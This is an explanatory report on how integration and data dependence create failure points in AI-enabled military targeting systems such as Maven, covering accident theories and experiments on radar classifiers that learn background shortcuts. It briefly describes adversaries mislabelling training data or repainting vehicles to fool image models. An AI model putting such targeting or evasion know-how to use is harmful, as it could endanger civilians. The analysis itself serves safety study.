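# How integration complexity and data dependence create failure points in military AI systems

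## What an AI-enabled military system consists of

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) mostly to handle information. Software picks out vehicles in drone video, combines reports from many sensors on one map, proposes which gun or aircraft could reach a target, and drafts documents. Most of these programs are decision-support systems, which sort, recommend or rank while a person formally decides. A smaller group of weapons can select and hit a target without further human input. In either case the AI depends on cameras, radio links, databases and other software, usually from several suppliers, and on people to act on what it produces.

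This sort of automation is older than the present interest in AI. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) points out that the Patriot and Aegis air defence systems of the 1980s could already engage incoming missiles by themselves once operators switched that mode on. Those systems followed rules supplied by human experts. Newer ones mostly rely on machine learning. Developers give a program many examples with the right answers attached, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its own answers come close. Engineers call the result a model, and nobody writes down the rule it ends up with. Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021), a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes such systems as "wholly dependent on their training data sets".

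That reliance is one case of *data dependence*, which means that a system's output depends on data the system did not create and often cannot check. *Integration* means joining separately built sensors, software, databases, weapons and teams to work as one system. Both produce *failure points*, which are components, hand-overs or procedures whose error can make the whole system produce a wrong or harmful result.

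The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting. The data company Palantir builds the system, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme founded in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system puts feeds from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on a single map, marks possible targets, and lets staff choose a weapon, order the strike and watch the result in the same interface.

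Much about Maven is secret, so an invented example is easier to follow. Suppose an army wants software that finds enemy armoured vehicles in drone video. This requires two chains of work, one that produces the model over months or years and another that runs each time a drone takes off.

### Development: from a task to a fielded model

The work begins with defining what the model must recognise. Army planners must decide whether "armoured vehicle" means every armoured vehicle the enemy drives or one type of tank from one country. They are responsible for that decision and give a written definition to the image collectors, who assume it will match what units meet in the field. If nobody thinks of bulldozers, which can look much like tanks from above, the collectors will not gather pictures of them, and the model will have no examples from which to learn the difference.

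The collectors then need many images of each vehicle, in different light, from different angles, partly hidden, and in infrared as well as daylight. Such images are scarce for military subjects. Johnson notes that some of the data are ready for use, some were never saved, and the rest have to come from exercises, war games or simulation. Secrecy rules may also restrict who can see the data. The drone units or intelligence agencies that own the footage pass on files, and the next team trusts that the files represent the enemy's vehicles as they will look in war, even if most of them show vehicles parked on a training ground in summer.

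Labellers, in this example a contractor's staff, draw a box around each vehicle and name it. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, uses the same armoured-vehicle task and identifies labelling as an early weakness, because there are too many images for analysts to verify that each one shows an enemy armoured vehicle. The developers who train the model therefore take the labels on trust. Training changes the model's numbers to bring its answer closer to the label, whether or not the label is correct, so a truck labelled "tank" makes the model more likely to mistake trucks for tanks.

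It is hard to judge from outside how many training images are enough. The maker of South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 frames. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) calculate that this equals about nine and a quarter hours of film at 24 frames a second, or less than four hours at 60. They doubt that this is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. The comparison is rough because, as they partly concede, well-chosen stills cover far more variety than continuous film. But the advertised figure is no better a guide, because it leaves out which seasons, landscapes and vehicles the frames show.

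Testers next score the model on images that the developers kept out of training, by counting the vehicles it misses and the other objects it mistakes for vehicles. If the test images came from the same collection as the training images, the score measures performance on that collection, but the unit that receives the model is likely to read it as a forecast for its own battlefield.

Fielding adds another owner, the integrator, which is the company that fits the model into the map software. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) examines how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, and some interviewees counted up to 70. One contractor, ECS Federal, brought companies in and dropped them as needs changed. The work ran in 90-day cycles of development, testing,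 feedback and production. Once, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it.

The quick repair was a good result, and it depended on soldiers noticing the problem and developers being within reach. Probasco chose the programme as a success story and relied heavily on interviews with people involved in it, so the case shows that quick repair is possible but not how often problems go unnoticed. Updating also creates a testing problem, because a test score applies only to the version tested. When one of twenty-odd suppliers replaces a component, everyone downstream has to trust that the old results still hold.

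### Use: from the drone to the damage report

The *targeting chain* is the series of steps from detecting an object to striking it and assessing the result. Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* lists the six steps in US doctrine as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The invented system uses ten parts to complete these steps. Their order can vary (some drones run the model on board, before any data reaches a network), but a typical arrangement is as follows.

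| Part | What it hands over | Owner | What the next step takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Video with a time and a position | Drone unit | The clock and position are right |
| Data link | The same video, compressed | Signals unit | The video is complete, recent and genuine |
| Data fusion | One map built from many reports | Software integrator | Reports of one vehicle concern the same vehicle |
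| Reference database | Maps, known sites, no-strike lists | Intelligence agency | The entries are still true |
| Model | A box, a label and a score | Model developer | The scene resembles the training images |
| Screen | A selection of detections, often in ranked order | Software integrator | Nothing important is missing |
| Operator | A confirmed target | Headquarters staff | The operator examined the evidence as well as the label |
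| Commander | An order to strike | Commander | The target is lawful and the coordinates are current |
| Weapon | An impact at those coordinates | Firing unit | The impact hit what the order named |
| Damage assessment | A report of the effects | Intelligence staff | The report is accurate enough to plan from |

A strike can go wrong even when every component works within its specification. Suppose the model labels a tank correctly but the drone's clock runs two seconds slow. If the tank is moving at 36 kilometres an hour (10 metres a second), the map shows it 20 metres from where it was at the recorded time. A ground radar reports the same tank in the right place. The fusion software must then treat the two reports as one vehicle or two, and on a cautious setting it will show two. The staff may then order a second strike on a tank that does not exist.

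The model's score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that expresses how closely part of an image matches the pattern the model learned, not a measured chance of being right. Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which a box appears on the screen. Raising it reduces false alarms but hides more real vehicles. The operator may never learn where the threshold lies. *AI Decision Support Systems*, an IAPS paper critical of these tools, argues that they structure the choices before a person enters the process. This also applies to the ranking of weapons. CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user picks a detected target and compares the available strike options by time, distance and fuel, the measures the designers chose to display.

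Integrating the parts saves much labour. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in March 2026 that staff had previously moved detections by hand between "eight or nine systems"; in September, the figure given in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, was "six, eight, ten". Probasco found that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne's targeting cell could match the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. She describes the manual process as slow and open to error at each stage, and there is no reason to think that retyping coordinates improved safety. But each manual hand-over also showed the target to another person, who might have objected, and integration removes that check along with the typing mistakes. It also spreads errors faster. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports that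 image detections of launchers, artillery and radars appear to the 18th Airborne's whole staff in real time, as a false detection would.

The chain also feeds the results of each strike back into targeting. After an attack, Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). In the invented system, a report that wrongly records a tank as destroyed removes a working tank from the map, and one that wrongly records a miss leads to another missile strike on a wreck.

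The ownership column is harder to fill in for a real system than for an invented one. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced Maven's vision models, while the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the software licences. A March 2026 memo moved oversight of the whole Maven Smart System to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which has since become the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who directs the programme. It may still have a director, but outside suppliers and members of Congress who find a fault need to know whom to tell.

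### Training data, live data and reference data

The armoured-vehicle system draws on data of three kinds, and each goes wrong in its own way.

*Training data* are collected before the system is deployed. An error in them becomes part of the model, so every drone that uses the model makes the same mistake under particular conditions, such as missing tanks in snow. Adding more drones of the same type does not help. Correcting the error requires new images and retraining.

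*Live sensor data* fail during use, and usually locally. Fog, a wet lens or a broken link spoils one feed for a while, and a second sensor elsewhere may fill the gap. Partial failure is more dangerous than a blank screen, which alerts the operator. A video that has frozen for ten seconds on an empty road looks the same as live video of an empty road.

*Reference databases* hold information the army already has, such as maps, lists of protected buildings and the positions of its own troops. A record can be accurate when an analyst enters it and wrong five years later, with nothing in the file to show that it is out of date. A strike can then hit the wrong place even if the camera and the model work perfectly, as appears to have happened at a school in Minab, Iran, which US intelligence maps did not show as a civilian site. Data on an army's own forces can also be hard to access. Mikolic-Torreira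 and Probasco examined ammunition resupply and air sortie planning, and concluded that access to data, more than software, was the main obstacle, because much of what the tools need sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Connecting those files would let software read them, but people would still have to keep them up to date.

### Image classifiers, fusion platforms and language models

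Wood and colleagues argue that debates about "military AI" go wrong by treating very different systems as the same, since a criticism of one type may not apply to another. Distinguishing between types is especially important for failure points.

An image classifier assigns labels to objects in camera images. The model in the armoured-vehicle example is one, as are the vision models that feed Maven. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules that let a drone finish its attack after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. Wood and colleagues see the main question for such weapons as whether the device reliably recognises the right object. No operator or commander acts between the label and the explosion, so several rows of the table above do not apply.

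Data-fusion platforms combine the output of classifiers with other data. CSIS reports that Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, and industry sources say the number has grown since. Every US combatant command used Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and more than 100,000 in September. According to *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025), Ukraine has its own platform, Delta, and has also used Palantir's MetaConstellation to combine commercial satellite images with classified intelligence, notably in the recapture of Kherson. A fusion platform can fail even when each feed is correct, by matching the wrong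 reports or by displaying an old map as prominently as fresh video.

Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text and produce text in response to requests. Their typical error is a fluent but false statement. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offers Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model, for work with material up to the sensitive but unclassified level. Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) gives the portal's peak reported use. Most of that use has little to do with weapons; the portal's version of ChatGPT is for planning, policy, logistics and administration. Errors are more serious on classified networks, where eight technology firms agreed with the Pentagon in May 2026 to deploy their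 AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

Maven also uses language models already. CSIS reports that, according to a former Maven technology chief, they can take in thousands of detections from the vision models and look for patterns over time. In the armoured-vehicle system, a language model would write a paragraph stating that a tank company is gathering near a bridge. If half the "tanks" were actually bulldozers, the paragraph would read just as well, and the reader would no longer see the boxes and scores that might have raised a doubt.

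The supplier of the language model can become a failure point. Maven relied on Anthropic's Claude. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal, although the model had not malfunctioned. Undersecretary Emil Michael said that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and that he could not easily start using other models, because fitting one into classified systems takes a lot of work.

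### Accidents and attacks

Accidental failures and deliberate attacks often involve the same weak point. The 18th Airborne's algorithm performed worse when weather changed how the images looked. The Modern War Institute describes an enemy exploiting the same dependence on appearance by learning that a model was trained on tanks in desert camouflage and repainting his own in woodland colours. Similarly, a tired labeller and a hostile one can give the same truck the same wrong label, and a developer who trusts the label cannot tell whether the error was deliberate.

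For the people defending the system, the main difference between accidental failures and those an enemy causes is that testing can estimate how often the accidental ones will happen. Suppose a model that detects armoured vehicles finds 95 of 100 tanks in a fair test. If weather and terrain in the field resemble those in the test, the army can expect to miss about one tank in twenty and plan for it. But if an enemy works out what the five missed tanks had in common and gives all his tanks that feature, the 95 per cent no longer predicts how many the model will find.

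## Theories of why complex systems fail

Testing can estimate how often each part of a targeting chain fails by accident. Forecasting how often the whole chain fails also requires an assumption about how those failures are related. Most sociologists, psychologists and engineers who study accidents think it is wrong to make the easiest assumption, that the failures are independent, but they disagree about what follows from this.

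### The arithmetic of chains and checks

The first eight parts of the invented army's chain run from the drone's sensor to the commander's order. Assume that each part works correctly 97 per cent of the time, that nobody downstream corrects an error, and that failures are independent, so a failure in one part doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. The chance that all eight work is then 0.97⁸, or about 0.78, so about 22 of every 100 orders would contain an error. For the whole chain to work 97 per cent of the time, each part would have to work about 99.6 per cent of the time.

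Checks are supposed to restore the reliability lost along the chain. Suppose two reviewers examine every proposed target and each misses 10 per cent of the wrong ones. If their errors are independent, both miss the same wrong target only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). But suppose both rely on the same database, and for 2 per cent of the wrong targets a false entry makes the target look legitimate. Both reviewers approve all of those, and they still make independent errors on the other 98 per cent. Their joint miss rate is then 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.01), or about 3 per cent, three times the rate if all their errors were independent.

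Adding a third reviewer would cut the figure that assumes independence to 0.1 per cent, but it would cut the real figure only to 2.1 per cent, and adding more reviewers could never bring that below 2 per cent. Keeping the original two reviewers and correcting half of the bad entries in the database would cut the real figure to 2.0 per cent, slightly lower than with a third reviewer.

In engineering, a *common-cause failure* occurs when several safeguards fail at once because they all rely on the same faulty thing. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which had flood walls and 13 backup generators. In 2011, a single tsunami came over the walls and disabled 12 of the generators.

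Shared causes of failure can make a system more or less reliable, depending on how its parts are arranged. In a chain, where every part has to work, it is better for failures to coincide. A chain of eight parts that each work 97 per cent of the time will work 78 per cent of the time if the parts fail independently, but 97 per cent if fog makes them all fail on the same occasions. Among checks, where one success is enough, failing together removes the benefit of having several. Testing the parts one at a time cannot show whether their failures will coincide.

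### Normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In Scharre's account, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hanging from other equipment hid the light that would have shown it. Then a relief valve opened and stuck. All this took 13 seconds. The operators, facing some 2,000 alarms, needed two hours and twenty minutes to discover the stuck valve.

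*Normal Accidents* (Perrow, 1999), first published in 1984, argues that a system with two properties will sooner or later have an accident in which small failures combine, however good its staff. The first property is *interactive complexity*, which means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot readily see. The second is *tight coupling*, which means that one step follows another too fast for anyone to catch an error between them. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure. The word is "not a statement of frequency", and the accidents may be very rare.

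The two properties form a grid, on which Perrow placed whole industries.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, the post office | Universities, research firms |

A targeting chain belongs on the right-hand side of Perrow's diagram, among systems with complex interactions. It closely resembles one of his cases, the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which scraped a sunken wreck near New Orleans. Some charts put the wreck in the wrong place and showed it as too deep, because nobody had corrected the depth for seasons of low water. Oil seeped through the gash into the pump room and then the engine room, where it exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. The accident began with an out-of-date record and became a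 disaster because oil could move between compartments that nobody had thought of as connected.

Whether the chain is also tightly coupled depends on the target. Perrow's signs of tight coupling are that delay is impossible, the steps have a fixed order, only one method will work, and there is little slack. An army attacking a depot can wait a day and send another drone, but it can't do that when attacking a missile launcher that will drive off in five minutes. The same software can therefore be part of a loosely coupled chain in one attack and a tightly coupled chain in another on the same afternoon. Commanders can sometimes choose how tightly coupled the chain is, whereas reactor operators cannot. Integration tightens the coupling because it removes the hours staff once spent moving detections between systems.

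Organisations running systems that are both complex and tightly coupled also face conflicting demands over who should make decisions, and they cannot fully meet both. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, summarises the argument that tight coupling calls for central control, because a small mishap can spread before anyone has time to confer, while complexity calls for decisions by the people on the spot who understand the equipment.

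### How a safeguard adds a failure point

Perrow especially doubted the usual remedy of adding another safeguard. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) cite the case in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* and accept his point about redundancy.

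A safeguard in a targeting chain can do harm even when it works as designed. Suppose an operator working alone misses 10 per cent of wrong targets, and the army adds software that screens targets first and catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. If the operator stays as careful as before, only 2 per cent get through (0.2 × 0.1). But the operator may come to trust the screening, and the errors it misses may be harder to spot. If the operator now misses 60 per cent of those, 12 per cent get through (0.2 × 0.6), which is more than without the software. The break-even point is a miss rate of 50 per cent. The software also needs its own copy of the no-strike list, which someone has to keep identical to the original.

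Dulac and colleagues nevertheless think Perrow is too pessimistic, because he treats redundancy as the only way engineers can improve safety. They prefer to remove a hazard or loosen the coupling, and they point out that a ship's designer can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. For the invented army, this might mean a compulsory ten-minute wait before any strike on a fixed target, which requires no new software and no knowledge of what might have gone wrong. The wait would be a disadvantage if the target were about to move, so commanders rather than engineers should decide whether to accept it.

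### High-reliability organisations and Sagan's reply

From the 1980s, researchers including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory, such as US aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credited these organisations' safety records to four habits: leaders gave safety the same priority as performance, staff studied near misses, several people watched for the same danger, and authority passed to whoever knew most when trouble started, even if that person was junior. The 18th Airborne's soldiers behaved much as these researchers recommend when they got developers to improve a weather-sensitive algorithm.

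Dulac and colleagues object that the organisations in these studies were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors so that there is time to correct a mistake. The carrier studies took place in peacetime, when a captain could delay or divert flights. Dulac and colleagues also quote La Porte and Consolini's own description of people working with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Machine learning makes that condition hard to meet, because a trained model has no written rules for its users to learn in the way a carrier's crew can learn how the arresting gear works.

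In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools against a harder case, the history of accidents and false alarms in the US nuclear arsenal. The US military had as much money and motive as any organisation to be highly reliable, but Sagan still found a long series of near misses. One involved a bomber that the US Air Force kept circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland as a safeguard. If contact with the radar was lost, the crew could report whether the base had been attacked. In January 1968 a fire broke out on board and the bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs. If it had hit the radar and one of the bombs had gone off, commanders in the United States would have received false evidence of a Soviet attack, which the flight was meant to prevent.

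Sagan also added politics to normal accident theory. Units hide near misses to protect themselves, investigators blame the operator on duty, and secrecy keeps one command from learning about another's mistakes. All three problems are likely with an AI targeting system whose errors are classified and whose supplier wants the contract renewed. High-reliability theorists can fairly reply that none of Sagan's cases ended in an accidental nuclear explosion.

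### Layers of defence and loops of control

Most accident investigators now picture accidents the way the British psychologist James Reason described them. *Human Error: Models and Management* (2000) compares an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. *Active failures* are slips by the people operating the system, such as confirming a bad label. *Latent conditions* are weaknesses that designers and managers introduced earlier or left uncorrected, such as a threshold set too low.

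In the invented chain, the slices would be the model, the operator, the no-strike list and the commander. The Swiss cheese model encourages investigators to look beyond the last person to touch the controls, but it can mislead them if they assume the slices are independent. Reason knew that one bad management decision can weaken several defences, but a drawing of stacked slices does not make this obvious. If the operator and commander read the same screen, fed by the same database, a single weakness may affect every defence.

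In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control instead of explaining accidents as a sequence of failures. Someone sets a limit the system must not cross, a controller (a person or a program) gives instructions to keep the system within it, and the controller receives feedback on what happened. The controller acts on a *process model*, its representation of the system's current state. Accidents happen when this model is wrong or nobody enforces the limit, even if every component works as designed. The case of the drone whose clock ran two seconds slow fits this account if the clock met its specification and nobody had set a limit on timing errors for moving targets.

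Leveson lists four ways control can go wrong, and all apply to an order to strike. The commander can fail to cancel a strike when a bus drives up, order a strike that should never happen, order a proper strike too late, or stop tracking a target too soon. Klare reports that the preliminary explanation of the Minab strike is a stale database entry, which is a wrong process model with no feedback to correct it.

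Engineers can use her method before an accident by writing down the limits and asking who enforces each one. However, it assumes that somebody has authority over the whole loop, and in the armoured-vehicle system the drone unit, the software integrator and the intelligence agency each control only part of it. It also assumes that feedback gets through, which is more reasonable in a chemical plant than in a war, where an enemy will jam the sensors.

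### Scharre on autonomous weapons

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, applied Perrow's theory to weapons that choose their own targets. He assumes that such a weapon usually works and asks what happens when it fails. The consequences depend on its *damage potential*, the harm it can do before a person can correct it. This potential grows with the size of the warhead, the number of shots, the weapon's speed and range, and above all the time between the failure and the correction.

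He compares weapons that might use the same sensor and software to attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Israeli Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours, searching for its own target. If the software mistakes friendly radars for hostile ones, the Harpy has far more time and space in which to find a friendly radar, although it can hit only once. A drone that carried several missiles and needed no approval to fire could repeat the mistake until it ran out of missiles.

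A person in the loop can correct an error if there is enough time left to act. Scharre recounts how in April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E used a weapon's camera to guide it towards the reported position of a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple, and the weapons officer steered it into an empty field. If the picture had cleared only two seconds before impact, the weapon would probably have hit the church.

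Scharre points out that many weapons running identical software will make identical mistakes, whereas people make different ones. Suppose 200 drones each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of attacking a wrong target on a given day. If the errors are independent, the army should expect one about every five days. If they all come from one flaw, triggered by a condition such as the presence of a new kind of friendly vehicle, all 200 drones will attack wrong targets on the same day, about once every 1,000 days. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so a test that reports only the average cannot distinguish them.

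Scharre's contrast between machines and people is weaker than he suggests for decision-support systems. If 200 operators see the same wrong label on the same map, their judgments are no longer independent. He also compares war with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when trading programs helped drive the main US share index down by nearly 10 per cent in minutes. Stock exchanges have since set up automatic halts, but no outside authority can impose one on enemies in battle.

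### Data, judgment and the conditions of war

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay begin with what machine learning does well, whereas Perrow began with machinery. Their *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information, such as labeling a patch of pixels "tank". Judgment means deciding what matters, such as how much risk to a nearby farm is acceptable to destroy a tank. They argue that as prediction becomes easier, good data and sound judgment become more valuable, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

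They sort military tasks by how much data is available and how difficult the judgments are. Machines do well where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics. People keep the advantage where data are scarce and judgment is hard, as in strategy. Intelligence work has plentiful data but requires difficult judgments, so it suits teams of people and machines. The dangerous combination is a clear goal with scarce data, which they label "automation risk" and illustrate with targeting error. For example, a program given a clear order to strike every tank east of a river will carry it out even if its data are bad.

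Goldfarb and Lindsay expect adversaries to attack data and judgment, the two ingredients machines cannot supply, by corrupting data and creating situations in which nobody agrees what the right action is. They also expect better prediction to make judgment more valuable. But Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, whom they cite, found that prediction and judgment support each other only "as long as judgment is not too difficult", and Goldfarb and Lindsay describe judgment in war as notoriously hard. Better prediction might therefore raise the value of judgment less than they expect.

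Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that commercial AI works because stable institutions surround it: shared technical standards, enforceable contracts, and customers who do much the same thing every day and leave records of it. War breaks out where such institutions are weak. Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell set out eight conditions for successful machine learning, including large sets of examples, clear feedback and a task that changes slowly. Lindsay finds nearly all of them hard to meet in combat. Only tolerance of error seems easier to meet in war, though not in operations such as a hostage rescue. If AI also speeds up war, as its supporters hope, the tasks it has to learn will change faster, making machine learning harder.

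Lindsay revives a warning from the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on President Reagan's missile defence programme. Parnas argued that the programme's software could not be trusted because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the war it was built for. He wrote that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and that a war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for them. He also thought it inconceivable that anyone could prove even a small part of the program correct. Such proofs are much easier to produce now, but they establish only that a program meets its specification. Parnas's deeper complaint was that nobody could write the specification without knowing what the enemy would do.

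The argument fits a sudden war better than a long one. After two years of fighting, an army has plenty of pictures of enemy tanks taken where it fights, and its programmers have had time to make many repairs, though it still has few examples of rare events. Lindsay predicted disappointment in 2023, but Maven has spread widely since. In *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran*, published in The Conversation in March 2026, he credits decades of investment in people and procedures, and argues that organisation explains the successes and failures of such systems better than technology does. He may be right, but the theory needs a way to measure institutions before a war starts, because otherwise every success could count as proof that the institutions were good enough.

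### Can anyone test these theories?

Critics have complained for decades that Perrow's theory is hard to test. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that its central ideas are ill defined and that it covers only a small share of accidents. Perrow admitted that he placed industries on the grid by his own judgment because he had no reliable measure. A clean safety record also can't count against the theory, since it predicts only that an accident will happen eventually. The high-reliability school cited aircraft carriers as a counterexample because they are complex, tightly coupled and safe. Dulac and colleagues answered that carriers must be simple and loosely coupled, and that their safety therefore supports Perrow. They give good reasons for the reclassification, but the theory can't be tested if counterexamples can always be reclassified.

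Past accidents do not settle which theory is right, because several theories fit each one. Scharre explains the Patriot missile system's 2003 shootdowns of friendly aircraft as normal accidents. Ding attributes most of the same problems to how the Army bought the software. He blames "waterfall" development, in which a contractor fixes the requirements at the start and soldiers try the product only at the end, when changes cost too much. He tests this theory by looking for hazards that people already knew about, that did not add complexity, and that better training could not fix. The test is sensible because a known and neglected fault is hard to call an unforeseeable interaction.

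Ding compares three accidents with one success, the Air Force's scheduling software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, which programmers had built in short cycles with its users. When the software faltered under the load of flights, the programmers fixed it within 12 hours. But Ding acknowledges that one 17-day operation proves little, and an error in this software might have left an aircraft short of fuel but would not have shot one down. A larger problem is that if the Pentagon built most of its software by the waterfall method, most accidents will involve waterfall software whatever the cause. Testing the theory would require the accident rates of similar systems built both ways.

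An army could test parts of these theories now. It could record the seconds between a proposed target and the order to fire, count how many of its checks rely on the same database, and plant false entries during an exercise to see how many reviewers catch them. If reviewers with separate sources caught no more false entries than reviewers who shared a source, that would be evidence against the common-cause argument.

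### One strike, seven investigators

Suppose the invented army destroys a bulldozer on a farm after mistaking it for a tank in a military depot. The depot closed four years ago. The model gave the bulldozer a score of 0.81, just above the threshold of 0.80. Two reviewers looked up the site in the database, and the order to fire came 40 seconds after the box marking the target appeared on the screen. Operators had complained during training that the screen did not show the age of a database entry, but the supplier had postponed fixing this until a later release.

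| Framework | What the investigator would look for | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow | How a near-threshold score and an old entry came to reinforce each other within 40 seconds | Slow the chain or simplify it |
| High reliability | Whether a junior operator could have stopped the strike, and what became of earlier near misses | Training, reporting, authority to halt |
| Reason | Which defences failed, and which managers had left them weak | Repair the defences and the conditions behind them |
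| Leveson | Who had the duty to keep entries current, and what feedback they received | Block strikes that rely on unchecked entries |
| Scharre | How many more strikes the same flaw could have caused before anyone stopped it | Human approval, limits on range and number |
| Goldfarb and Lindsay | Whether the data suited the task, and who decided that a score of 0.80 was enough | Better data, people able to question it |
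| Ding | What became of the operators' complaint | Bring users in when the design begins |

Most of these inquiries could use the same evidence, but they would recommend different responses. The high-reliability school would give operators more freedom to depart from procedure, while Leveson would first want to know whether they understand what the procedure protects against. Perrow would call another such accident inevitable unless the system changes, and Ding would call this one preventable because the operators had already described the fault. They would also disagree about adding a third reviewer, since the high-reliability school values extra checks and Perrow distrusts additions of any kind. In this case, the investigator can settle the disagreement by finding out which source the third reviewer would have used to look up the depot.

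## Experiments on models facing unfamiliar data

The model in that case misidentified a bulldozer as a tank, with a score of 0.81. An army that buys such a model needs to know how often the model will make such mistakes in places its developers never photographed. Researchers have measured the problem on radar images and aerial photographs, and a few figures from military programmes have become public. In most of these tests accuracy fell sharply, and in at least one the model's confidence scores did not reflect the drop.

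### Distribution shift and shortcuts

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection, distinguishes several forms. Snow changes the range of images that reach the model but not their correct labels. A different enemy changes the mix of vehicles on the ground. The link between an object and its surroundings can also change, for example when an army that used to park its tanks in rows hides them in woods. A new war may bring all these changes at once. Shift can also happen slowly. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives the example of dirt building up on a sensor, and notes that even a sensor software update can alter the data enough to matter.

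A model can fail on unfamiliar data because it can learn from any feature that separates the labels in its training images, even one that isn't part of the object. Suppose the collectors photographed every tank on grass and every truck on gravel. A model that used only the texture of the ground would label every training image correctly, and it would also pass a test on held-out images from the same collection. In the field, it would label a truck on grass as a tank. Researchers call a misleading feature like ground texture a shortcut.

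### Radar classifiers that recognise the ground

The best-studied case is synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground using radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a set of SAR images from a US military research programme. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists MSTAR's ten vehicle types, including two tanks, four armoured personnel carriers and a bulldozer. Modern networks correctly identify about 99 per cent of the test images.

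Much of that success may come from recognising backgrounds rather than vehicles. The collectors often imaged all the vehicles of one type against the same background, according to *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023). *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) adds that networks tend to rely more on local texture than on shape, so they can easily use the ground as a cue.

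Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how accurately a network could identify vehicles from the surrounding ground alone. Shaya blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, then trained and tested the network on these frames. It identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Shaya repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes, whose creators had criticised MSTAR's link between target and background.

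| Test | Whole image | Background only | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

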